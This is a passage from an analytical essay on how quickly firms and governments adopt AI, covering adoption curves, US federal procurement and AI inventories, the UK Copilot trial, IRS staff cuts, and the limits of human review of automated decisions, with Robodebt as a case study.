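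Narayanan has said what would change his mind about these propositions. He told Cotra that evidence of skills learned in games or simulations carrying over well to open-ended work would count against the speed limit. He would also find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he expects costs to fall. At the time, he had seen no evidence that more computing power alone would make agents reliable.

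Narayanan and Cotra also agreed that how much staff at AI companies defer to AI would be a useful test. Cotra imagined having access to the companies' internal records and seeing staff defer to AI across broad areas, with AI systems leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Cotra said such transparency would help show whether we are in the world she fears. Records showing little deference should make her less worried.

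*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan would reconsider his view if a general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. That period is almost over. Whether today's agents meet this condition depends on how often an assistant may fail and still count as working.

The *AI 2027* view is easier to refute because it gives dates. If AI research becomes largely automated and capability grows no faster, Alexander's main argument fails. If a few more years pass without anything like the scenario, its timing is also wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they consider such scenarios meaningful only within the other worldview. Their forecast of "decades" therefore has no intermediate milestones. It would still be wrong if AI had reorganised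 most large institutions by the early 2030s, though the causal chain behind it might hold.

### The "fastest adoption ever" charts

The two camps even disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. The research organisation Epoch AI took ChatGPT's first 100 million users as a clear example of fast adoption, and its *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* makes a similar comparison with the personal computer and the internet.

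Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the popular version of the chart comparing ChatGPT's early growth with that of other services includes Spotify, which at first accepted users by invitation only. It leaves out Pokémon Go and the social network Threads, which grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster early on. Threads gained many of its users through Instagram and then turned out to be, in their words, "something of a dud". Because the chart counts sign-ups, it doesn't show whether people kept using each service.

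The comparison with personal computers is harder to dismiss. In a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, whereas only 20% had adopted the PC within three years of its own. They object that PCs were expensive and that the comparison ignores hours of use. They are right about hours, since people who had paid for a computer probably used it more than occasional users use a free chatbot. But a lower price is a reason for AI to spread faster, so it doesn't undermine the comparison. OODA Loop's *Uneven geographic and enterprise AI adoption* lists ease of use and existing digital infrastructure among the reasons why the share of US employees using AI at work rose from 20% to 40% in two years.

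Another reader of AI as Normal Technology accepted that user counts exaggerate adoption but pointed to the revenue of AI companies, which has grown faster than that of almost any earlier business. Revenue is better evidence because people seldom pay for things they don't value. But the same reader noted that some of the growth comes from models that produce more text for the same question, and that some subscribers hardly use what they pay for.

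In the United States, as in Ireland, surveys give higher figures than usage data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* describes a survey in which 62% of Americans said in May 2026 that they used generative AI for work or in their personal lives. Microsoft's estimate for the same quarter was 33%. Surveys may overstate use because people remember a single use as a habit, but they can also miss AI inside other products, such as autocomplete, that people don't think of as AI.

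Narayanan and Kapoor offer a good explanation of why AI seems to be spreading so quickly. People who got the internet in the 1990s often waited years for cheaper computers and faster connections, and meanwhile learned a little at work or at a friend's house. Today a new capability reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it, and mostly they decide not to. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, though it feels dramatically faster. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has complained that adoption "does feel surprisingly slow," according to The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026). He has products to sell, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the famous charts of ChatGPT's rapid growth.

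### Fitting a curve to US firms

Researchers often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S. Adoption starts slowly because few people can show others how to use the technology. It speeds up as users multiply, then slows again as fewer non-users remain. If *a* is the share that has adopted at time *t*, the curve is

*a(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))*

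Here *K* is the ceiling, the share that will ever adopt. The growth rate *r* sets how steep the curve is, and *m* is the date at which adoption reaches half the ceiling. Rearranging the formula gives

*ln(a / (K − a)) = r(t − m)*

The left-hand side rises in a straight line over time, so anyone who assumes a ceiling can draw the whole curve from two readings.

The US Census Bureau's business survey provides two such readings. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that firms expected the rate to reach 22% within six months. After eight months, the rate on the same question was 22%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Earlier figures are not comparable because the survey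 now asks a broader question.

Take the readings as 18% in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, and assume that every firm will eventually adopt:

1. In November the left-hand side was ln(18/82), or −1.516.
2. In July it was ln(22/78), or −1.266. It had risen by 0.251 in eight months, or about 0.0313 a month.
3. At 50% it will be ln(50/50), which is 0. To get there it must rise by another 1.266, which takes about 40 months.

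Half of US firms would then be using AI in November 2029. The same steps with lower ceilings give very different futures:

| Assumed ceiling | July 2027 | July 2028 | July 2029 | Half of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29.1% | 37.4% | 46.6% | Late 2029 |
| 60% | 28.6% | 35.3% | 41.5% | Spring 2031 |
| 40% | 27.6% | 32.1% | 35.3% | Never |

All three curves pass exactly through both readings, so the data give no reason to prefer one. By July 2027 they are still only 1.5 percentage points apart, a gap that ordinary survey error could hide. The growth rate is uncertain too. With a ceiling of 100%, the halfway date would have been early 2029 if the second reading had been 23%, and early 2031 if it had been 21%. The formula also assumes a constant growth rate, which a new product or a change in the law could alter.

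Even the highest curve takes nearly twelve years to go from 10% to 90% of firms, which would be faster than factory electrification but slower than the scenario in *AI 2027*. The curve also tracks only a firm's first use of AI. Among adopters, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, so only about 8% of all firms used it in more than three. Two-thirds of adopters used AI to help people with their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. Bonney and colleagues also found workers using AI in 23% of firms, though only 18% had adopted it in a business function, so some workers probably started using it on their own initiative.

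The types of firms that have not adopted AI are better evidence about the ceiling than an extension of the adoption curve. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50–60% already use AI, which rules out a 40% ceiling for that group. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the national rate from 18% to 32%, because adoption is concentrated in large firms. But small firms are far more numerous and dominate an unweighted count, so a national ceiling of 40% would require most of them never to adopt AI. That becomes less likely if AI is added to the accounting and booking software they already pay for, although many owners might then use AI every day without reporting it to the Census Bureau.

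## Why government agencies adopt late and may then adopt in haste

No rival can take over a government agency's work. Its adoption of AI therefore depends far more than a firm's does on what its officials stand to gain or lose, and on rules that apply even when everyone wants the new system.

### Why officials wait

Officials who introduce a new system often see none of the money it saves, but they get the blame if it fails. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) mentions failures in the Netherlands and Australia that caused serious financial and psychological harm. The Dutch failure contributed to the fall of the country's government.

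Brookings interviewed technologists from eight US agencies. Several who had turned a trial into a larger system said it helped greatly to have a supervisor who explicitly let them experiment. White House directives under both Biden and Trump also made it easier to justify experimenting. Staff may also hesitate because the Trump administration has linked AI to job cuts, and few people want to help test a system that could eliminate their own position.

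An official who fears blame may reject a tool that is worth its risks, then accept a worse one during a scandal. Suppose a tool would save the invented benefits office $1 million a year, but has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing so many claims that correcting the errors would cost $5 million. On average, the office would gain $750,000. The director keeps none of the savings and would probably lose her job if the tool failed, so she turns it down. Then the backlog of claims becomes a scandal, and she has a 30% chance of losing her job if she does nothing. She would now accept even a tool with a 25% chance of failure, provided it cleared the backlog, although the office would lose $250,000 on average.

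Other delays come from routine procedures rather than fear. US agencies start preparing a budget a year and a half before the financial year begins, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by then. Security officials approve a system as it stands on one date and typically have to reassess it after a major change, which is a problem for AI because suppliers keep updating their models. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to survey the public about a new service may wait six to nine months for permission.

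Old computer systems add to the delay, though AI may help replace them. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, has a central file that still runs on a 60-year-old programming language, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The IRS is developing AI tools that read the old code, explain it and draft a modern replacement. It expects these tools to help it modernise sooner, in some cases by years.

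### How FEMA bought a planning tool

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies. One was by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which wanted generative AI to help communities draft parts of their hazard mitigation plans. These plans set out how a community will limit the damage from future disasters. Such a purchase goes through five steps:

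1. *Defining the need.* The agency works out its requirements, studies the market and plans the contract. It should consult specialists in data, security, privacy and law, but often has too few of them. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) struggled to write criteria for comparing bids for another AI tool because they lacked technical expertise.
2. *Choosing a contract.* A new contract would have let FEMA write terms for its own needs. But VA officials told GAO that new contracts can take two years to award, including up to a year for approval. FEMA had deadlines that it could not meet this way, so it used an existing contract. It ordered from a government catalogue of approved suppliers with agreed prices.
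3. *Agreeing terms.* Federal guidance says that AI contracts should cover data, intellectual property, privacy and the risk of getting locked in to one supplier. The existing contract limited what FEMA could add about AI.
4. *Approving security.* An official has to authorise the system before anyone uses it. Cloud services also go through FedRAMP, a security review that covers the whole federal government.
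5. *Overseeing the supplier.* The agency should keep checking that the tool works. Under the existing contract, FEMA could not require the supplier to carry out further tests to improve the planning features.

FEMA gave up some testing to meet a deadline, though no national emergency forced it to. The normal procedure was so slow that a shortcut with weaker safeguards became the sensible choice. GAO picked its 13 cases for variety, so they can't show how often this happens.

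Agencies acquire some AI without going through most of these steps because suppliers add it to software the agencies are buying anyway. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, acquired a program for tracking building maintenance and got a chatbot it had not asked for. GAO warns that contracts without terms on AI expose agencies to unexpected costs and to models that become less reliable over time.

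### The adoption-gap argument

Lizka Vaintrob links slow adoption to later haste in Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), an essay about the US federal government. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Government adopts AI more slowly than industry. The causes are old and will probably persist, so the gap will widen as AI improves.
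2. A wide gap leaves government unable to respond to dangers that AI creates, or to supervise companies that use AI better than it does.
3. Pressure to catch up builds until a crisis or a sudden change of political priorities sets off a rush.
4. Agencies in a hurry cut back on security, testing and training. By then AI systems are more capable, so a failure can do more harm.
5. Steady adoption now is therefore safer than slow adoption followed by a rush.

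The third premise is the least certain, because a crisis can also stop adoption, especially if AI caused it. A minister who has just apologised for one automated system will hesitate to buy another. The conclusion also assumes that agencies learn by adopting. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies gave details, so the contractors may keep much of the experience.

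Vaintrob favours adoption but warns that hasty integration, even now, could let outsiders exploit government systems, put unsafe AI into use or speed up an arms race. For now, she recommends looking for measures that make adoption both easier and safer, such as hiring technical experts, simplifying procurement and modernising data systems. She also supports measures that greatly help one of these goals while doing little harm to the other, such as better cybersecurity, testing before AI enters high-stakes work, and direct help for key agencies.

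She also wants people to prepare for two ways this could fail. In the first, the federal government adopts so little AI that its state capacity (its ability to carry out what it has decided) collapses, leaving it largely ineffective and easy to attack or manipulate. As a backstop, she suggests developing private or foreign alternatives for key government functions and working directly with AI companies on safety. In the second, the government rushes to integrate advanced AI after a crisis or a change of priorities. For this she proposes "emergency teams" of AI experts whom agencies could borrow, and a few simple guardrails prepared in advance.

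Agencies would have to adopt this outside help too, in the middle of a crisis. A program written by a charity would still need approval, a contract and trained users, which might take as long as building one inside the government. This is a serious problem for software but less of one for guardrails, which an agency can copy into its own rules. Borrowed experts would fall somewhere in between because some posts need security clearance.

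FEMA could already buy quickly through an existing contract, but that contract lacked suitable terms on AI. Its experience suggests that if officials added standard clauses on testing and data to existing contracts now, agencies could buy quickly in a crisis without giving up those protections. Agencies would first need to record which clauses work, and GAO found that none of the four it examined was systematically collecting such lessons.

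### What the federal inventory counts

US agencies have had to list their uses of AI since an executive order of December 2020. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings puts the increase at 69% because it starts from a higher 2024 count.

FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reports that the 2024 inventory eventually listed 2,133 AI uses. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* contains a consolidated version dated 16 December 2024. The lower figure probably comes from an early version like this one, compiled before the last entries arrived, so 2,133 is the better baseline.

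| Comparison | Earlier count | 2025 count | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | 710 | 3,611 | 409% |
| From 2024, lower count | 1,757 | 3,611 | 106% |
| From 2024, final count | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| From 2024, final count, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |

The last row leaves out the space agency NASA, whose entries rose from 18 to 425. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency had not greatly changed its use of AI but had started listing research projects it previously omitted. OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that runs the inventory. About 9% of the 2025 entries describe uses that agencies had already retired.

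Other rules keep the total down. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies don't have to report at all. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising reports and writing code. If 50 offices use the same assistant for first drafts, the agency can report it once, on a separate list. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists only products of this kind. Agencies like this one may explain why Government Executive counts 56 participating agencies and Brookings only 41.

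An agency's public list of AI uses can be much shorter than its internal one. In December 2024, the IRS reported 49 uses publicly but had 107 on its internal list. GAO also found AI tools for building criminal cases that were on neither list. Of the uses on the internal list, 43 had begun before August 2022 but were not added until 2023 or later, so part of the recorded growth came from officials finding AI they already had.

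Even so, most agencies that reported in both years listed more uses in 2025, and the growth excluding NASA is too large to dismiss. But among uses whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were still in trials or at an earlier stage.

Five agencies account for just over half of the total: the Department of Health and Human Services with 447 uses, NASA with 425, the VA with 367, the Department of Energy with 340 and the Department of Justice with 314. Brookings calculates that the average large agency reported 211 uses, compared with 48 at midsize agencies and five at small ones. Large agencies' share of the total rose from 69% to 76% in a year, and would still have risen to about 73% without NASA. A small agency may therefore have almost no experience of AI when it has to handle a crisis.

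Agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" uses, in which AI provides the principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. The inventory lists 445 of these for 2025. More than 85% of those already in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks. The agencies may have tested these systems, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

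An agency's chief AI officer may also waive precautions that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". This exception would be easiest to justify in a crisis, when Vaintrob expects safeguards to weaken. The agency must publish a summary of each waiver, so researchers could test her prediction by counting waivers after the next emergency.

### Britain's trials of an office assistant

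A long list of uses doesn't show whether AI improves an agency's work. To find out, British departments tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into word processing, email and meeting software. From October to December 2024, 20,000 staff in 12 organisations had licences. *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Horton, 2025) reports that they saved 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. But users reported this figure themselves in a study of their perceptions, according to Microsoft's *AI Data Drop*, and people who like a tool may overestimate the time it saves.

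The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, examined its own part of the trial more closely in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It wanted to assess the risks and benefits and identify which staff gained most. The department gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to randomly chosen staff. About 300 participants agreed to let evaluators analyse their data, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*. The evaluators combined usage records with diaries, interviews and exercises in which they watched people work, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Study in UK*.

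Most tasks took slightly less time with Copilot, and writing showed the largest savings, but scheduling and making images took longer. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) quotes the central result: the evaluation "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity".

This does not show that Copilot had no effect on productivity. Three months is a short time, volunteers may differ from their colleagues, and a trade ministry has no sales figures to measure its output by. Bottlenecks might also make small time savings disappear. If an official drafts a briefing 20 minutes faster but it still waits two days for approval, the minister receives it at almost the same time.

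Departments went ahead without waiting for better evidence. Microsoft, which sells the product, says nine of the 12 organisations kept their licences and the government has since expanded to 31,000 licences. British ministers were also aiming to save £45 billion a year through higher public-sector productivity, and AI was central to the plan. When a tool comes from an existing supplier and mainly helps with emails and documents, officials may find adopting it easier than refusing it.

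### Fewer staff and more pressure to adopt

In the United States, the government's own staff cuts have created some of the pressure that Vaintrob predicted. Nearly 378,000 employees left 22 major federal agencies in 2025, according to GAO. Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that the administration pushed almost 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications staff out of government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that an "AI boom" would make up for at least part of the losses at the IRS, according to FedScoop (2026). In August 2025, the Treasury's chief information officer ordered its technology teams to integrate approved AI tools into their work immediately.

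By then, the IRS had lost many of the people who could have done this. Its research and analytics unit lost 63 employees who worked on AI full-time or part-time, and the team that oversees AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff. Another team, which supported 11 AI projects, lost half its members, and the IRS paused or suspended support for 10 of the projects. The procurement office shrank by over 40%, although about 80% of the agency's AI uses involved contractors. A hiring freeze prevented the IRS from replacing the specialists, and GAO found that the agency had not worked out which AI skills it needed.

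The cuts also made the AI that the IRS already had less useful, because it complements the work of staff. One official said the agency might never deploy a model for choosing which tax returns to audit, because it might no longer have the staff to do the audits. Fewer audits also produce less data on which returns contain errors, and the agency needs that data to train its models.

This only partly fits Vaintrob's argument. As she feared, political pressure for rapid adoption came while the IRS's ability to oversee AI was shrinking. But no outside crisis caused the pressure, and its early result was stalled projects. An agency with too few specialists may be unable to rush even when ministers order it to, which is closer to her scenario of collapsing state capacity.

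Since 2025, agencies have probably narrowed their gap with industry in access to AI but fallen further behind in the skills needed to integrate it. FedScoop reports that a senior OMB official told a conference that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. He was promoting the government's record, and deployment figures don't measure how many people used the chatbots. Still, this is rapid progress for institutions known for slow procurement, and only 22% of US firms reported using AI in a business function in mid-2026.

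The evidence on skills points the other way. Federal agencies advertised 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI in 2024. From the start of 2025 until Brookings published its report in April 2026, they advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Over roughly the same period, more of the large firms in McKinsey's survey began scaling AI agents. These measures are not directly comparable. The administration has also announced a US Tech Force to bring in specialists for two-year terms. They could quickly replace some of the lost technical skill, but they will need career staff to explain the old databases and procurement rules, and many of those staff have left.

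## When human review of AI decisions stops working

Staff cuts have left some agencies with too few people to build their AI or check it. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT and security manager at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wants AI tools to do the work and then report back to staff (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about IT and security, where he would give the tools few privileges and monitor them constantly. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep people in the loop.

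These remarks can't show how many agencies have reached this point, but any organisation can reach it if AI produces decisions faster than the organisation can hire people to check them.

### Delegation and the cost of checking

Economists analyse delegation with the principal–agent model. In the invented benefits office, the director is the principal, and her agent may be a caseworker or an AI system. She sees outcomes, such as how many claims the office closes and how many people complain. To learn more about the agent's conduct, she has to check individual cases, which takes staff time. The textbook model also assumes that the agent has its own interests, like a caseworker who wants to go home early. The model works for AI without that assumption, because a system with no interests can still make mistakes that the director doesn't see.

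Checking a case saves the office money if

*e × c × L > k*

Here *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *c* is the share of errors that a reviewer catches, *L* is what an uncorrected error costs the office, and *k* is the cost of the check. Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of errors, an error costs $500 and a check costs $3. A check prevents $4 of losses on average, so it is worth making. If a better model halves the error rate, a check prevents only $2, and the office saves money by ending review. Claimants are then worse off than before the model improved, because the number of wrong decisions that get through rises from 20 to 50 in every 10,000.

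The office may also check too little because *L* leaves out most of the harm. If a family wrongly loses its housing support and never complains, the mistake costs the office almost nothing.

An office can delegate to AI in four ways, which differ in how much people check its work. With *advice*, the system suggests an answer and a caseworker decides. With a *decision subject to approval*, the system decides, but nothing happens until a person agrees. With a *decision subject to sampling*, decisions take effect at once and people check some of them. With a *decision without review*, nobody looks at a case unless someone complains.

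Officials can stop reviewing the decisions they approve without anyone changing a rule. In the benefits office, the official who has to sign every refusal could sign 800 a day and still obey the law. She also acts on the director's behalf, and the director can count her signatures but can't see how carefully she read the files. Salesforce, a software company, has said that its AI agents at the IRS will not make final decisions, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). That assurance doesn't specify how long the person who does make them will spend on each one.

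### Ten reviewers and 10,000 cases

Suppose a national agency has ten reviewers who each work 480 minutes a day. Together they can review 960 cases a day for five minutes each. The AI system gets 1% of cases wrong, and a five-minute review catches 80% of the errors. The 960 cases contain about ten errors, and the reviewers catch about eight.

The agency then extends the system to 10,000 cases a day and keeps the same ten reviewers. If they look at every case, they have 29 seconds for each. If they still take five minutes, they can check only 9.6% of the cases. The system now makes 100 errors a day, and reviewers who check a random sample of that size catch about eight of them (100 × 0.096 × 0.8). That is as many as before, but they now miss about 92 instead of two. To give every case five minutes, the agency would need about 104 reviewers.

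Spending 29 seconds on every case would work better than reviewing the sample if it caught more than 8% of the errors. It probably would if most errors were obvious, such as a missing date of birth. But it takes minutes to check whether the system has wrongly counted a lodger as a claimant's partner, and a hurried signature makes the case look properly checked. A random sample at least gives the agency an estimate of the error rate. If reviewers who normally find eight errors a day find 25, the agency knows something has gone wrong and can stop the system. This doesn't help people whose cases fell outside the sample unless the agency goes back and reviews those cases.

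The agency can do better by choosing the cases most likely to be wrong. If the riskiest 9.6% contain half of all errors, the reviewers catch 40. The Dutch tax authority selects cases in a similar way. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) explains that computers decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns the authority receives each year, and rules about fraud risk select the rest for officials. But because these rules select taxpayers who may be cheating, officials may never see a case in which the computer has charged an honest person too much.

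### A company that doubled its output

Software developers propose changes to a program in pull requests, which colleagues normally review before the company merges them into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used detailed records of these reviews to follow 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026.

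| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. These figures imply that the number of changes with human comments rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

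A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and had nothing to add. He and colleagues also found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. This is good evidence that a firm can review less without immediate damage. However, these measures miss defects nobody has noticed, and they don't measure whether the code is becoming harder to maintain. A software company can also undo a bad change fairly easily, but a tenant who wrongly loses housing support may lose their flat before anyone corrects the decision.

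AI-written code seems to need at least as much checking as code that people write. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than the same author's other changes, after adjusting for size.

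Even with enough time, people may rely too heavily on a system that is usually right. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, AI made knowledge workers perform worse on tasks beyond the model's abilities. Groothuis and Svensson found something similar in 2000 among civil servants who used expert systems, which are programs that apply written rules. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) reports that legal quality rose strongly when the software fully supported a decision. Most errors occurred when its support was incomplete and officials trusted it anyway, which is when an office most needs a person's judgement. Neither study measured how often people miss errors in AI decisions about benefits, so the 80% catch rate in the example above is an assumption, and perhaps a generous one.

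### From caseworkers to system designers

Reviewing individual cases also becomes less useful when the important choices happen elsewhere. Bovens and Zouridis trace this change in the Dutch student grant system, where officials once had wide freedom to choose within the rules. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Officials might also give a woman less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis call this kind of agency a street-level bureaucracy.

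From the mid-1960s, computers took over the agency's decision-making one step at a time. By the early 1980s, officials "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision, and the agency was becoming a screen-level bureaucracy. In the last stage, the system-level bureaucracy, applicants enter their own data, software decides, and a person looks at the case only if the applicant objects.

By then, discretion belongs to the people who translate the law into software, who must decide what vague terms mean and which records to use. The designers of the grants software chose a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. When a designer misreads a rule, the mistake harms everyone to whom the rule applies, not just one caseworker's clients.

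Appeals work well against a caseworker's mistakes, because a court can review the file and correct the decision. If the fault is in the software, the same error affects thousands of other people, most of whom will never appeal. A successful appeal helps them only if someone traces the error to the rule and reopens the old cases. In the two Dutch systems that Zouridis and colleagues examined, for child benefit and income tax, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software. The systems also could not easily apply corrections to past decisions.

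Automated decision systems also make it harder to hold anyone accountable. The official at the help desk did not choose the rule, the designer never saw the case, and the minister probably never discussed the detail that caused the harm. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regard building these systems as a form of lawmaking that parliament should be able to inspect. They also propose that agencies publish their decision rules and adopt hardship clauses, which let officials depart from a rule when it produces an unjust result.

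Few people would want to return to the old grants office, where staff could look out of the window to see who came by car. Zouridis and colleagues credit the newer software systems with faster and more equal treatment.

The Dutch systems follow rules that someone wrote, but no designer decides in advance how a language model will treat an unusual claim. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares such models to judges, because both interpret general language in cases that lawmakers did not foresee. But judges give reasons that other judges can examine, and higher courts can overrule them. Even if an agency published the instructions it gives a model, a claimant could not work out the model's decision from them the way she could work out her grant from a formula.

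### What went wrong in Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency had long compared benefit claimants' reported earnings with their tax records. Its staff could investigate about 20,000 mismatches a year. An officer asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, usually wrote to the employer. The officer could divide the yearly income evenly over the period in question only as a last resort.

In 2016 the agency launched an automated system that sent about 20,000 letters a week, and the media named it Robodebt. *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a Commonwealth Ombudsman paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, describes two changes. People now had to find and enter their own earnings, sometimes from six years earlier. If they didn't, the system averaged their yearly income and calculated a debt from the result.

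A student might earn $26,000 in half a year of work, then claim benefits for the other half and truthfully report no income. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights assigns $1,000 to each, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight she claimed benefits.

A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that this method broke social security law and was frequently wrong, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). By then the government had cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and promised to repay the money.

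People set the unlawful policy of accepting averaged income as proof of a debt and making claimants disprove the debt. Officers could have applied the same rule by hand, and Services Australia, which now runs the payments, lists a manual process as the scheme's first version. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, but the proposal sent to Cabinet did not mention averaging.

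With automation, the agency expected to make 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, about 39 times as many as its staff could investigate by hand. Automation also removed the officer who might have telephoned an employer or noticed that a debt made no sense. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm".

Averaging and automation reinforced each other. Under its old rule, the agency could have used software to send the letters, but officers would still have had to obtain payroll records before raising most debts. Averaging removed that step, which made automation on this scale possible. Without automation, the agency would still have raised unlawful debts by averaging, but against far fewer people. Robodebt did not use AI in the modern sense, but a more capable model applying the same rule would have produced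 the same debts.

More reviewers might have found the fault quickly by comparing a few dozen debts with payslips. But some officials already knew about the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one of them intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither official for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. The Ombudsman had decided in April 2017 that the system complied with the law, and the agency kept using it until late 2019. Like the benefits office's director, an outside reviewer sees only part of what officials do and depends on them to learn much of the rest.

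### Using AI to check AI

If people don't have time to check every case, AI could do some of the checking. In the example of the ten reviewers, suppose a second AI system examines all 10,000 cases. It flags 80 of the 100 errors and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 correct decisions. The reviewers then receive 575 cases, which they can easily check in a day. If they again catch 80% of the errors in the cases they check, they find 64 errors instead of eight.

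This improvement depends on the second system making different mistakes from the first. In Robodebt, a second program that also treated averaging as valid would have confirmed every debt. If both systems misapply the same rule, and that causes 50 of the 100 errors, the checker can flag at most the other 50. At the same 80% rate it flags 40, and the reviewers catch 32. False alarms also have to be fairly rare. If the checker wrongly flagged 10% of correct decisions, the reviewers would receive 1,070 cases, more than they have time for.

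AI review has not yet relieved software developers of the extra work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that it eliminates the difficulties caused by a larger volume of changes. Its interviews suggest that developers may turn to AI review because they already have too much to check. They also need to check the AI's comments, which 89% of developers reported doing. The stable quality at the company He and colleagues studied is more encouraging. It is consistent with AI reviewers catching serious mistakes, though the study can't show that they did.

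AI could also help people challenge decisions. An agency's system could record the evidence behind each decision and explain the decision in the claimant's own language, and the claimant could use a chatbot to draft an appeal. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* notes that the Royal Commission wanted people to know when a decision about them is automated and how to contest it. Robodebt's early letters did not clearly explain income averaging, and some never reached former claimants who had moved.

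A clear explanation from a language model may still misdescribe what produced the decision. Appeals also miss many errors, because some people don't notice a mistake or can't face a dispute, and hardly anyone appeals against a payment that is too high. Making appeals easy also adds to the reviewers' work. If 5% of the 10,000 people appealed, the ten reviewers would have 500 cases on top of the 575 that the checker flagged, which is again too many.

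Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* argues that Australia's reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of failures like Robodebt. For example, an agency can have an excellent appeals procedure and still reward its managers for raising more debts.

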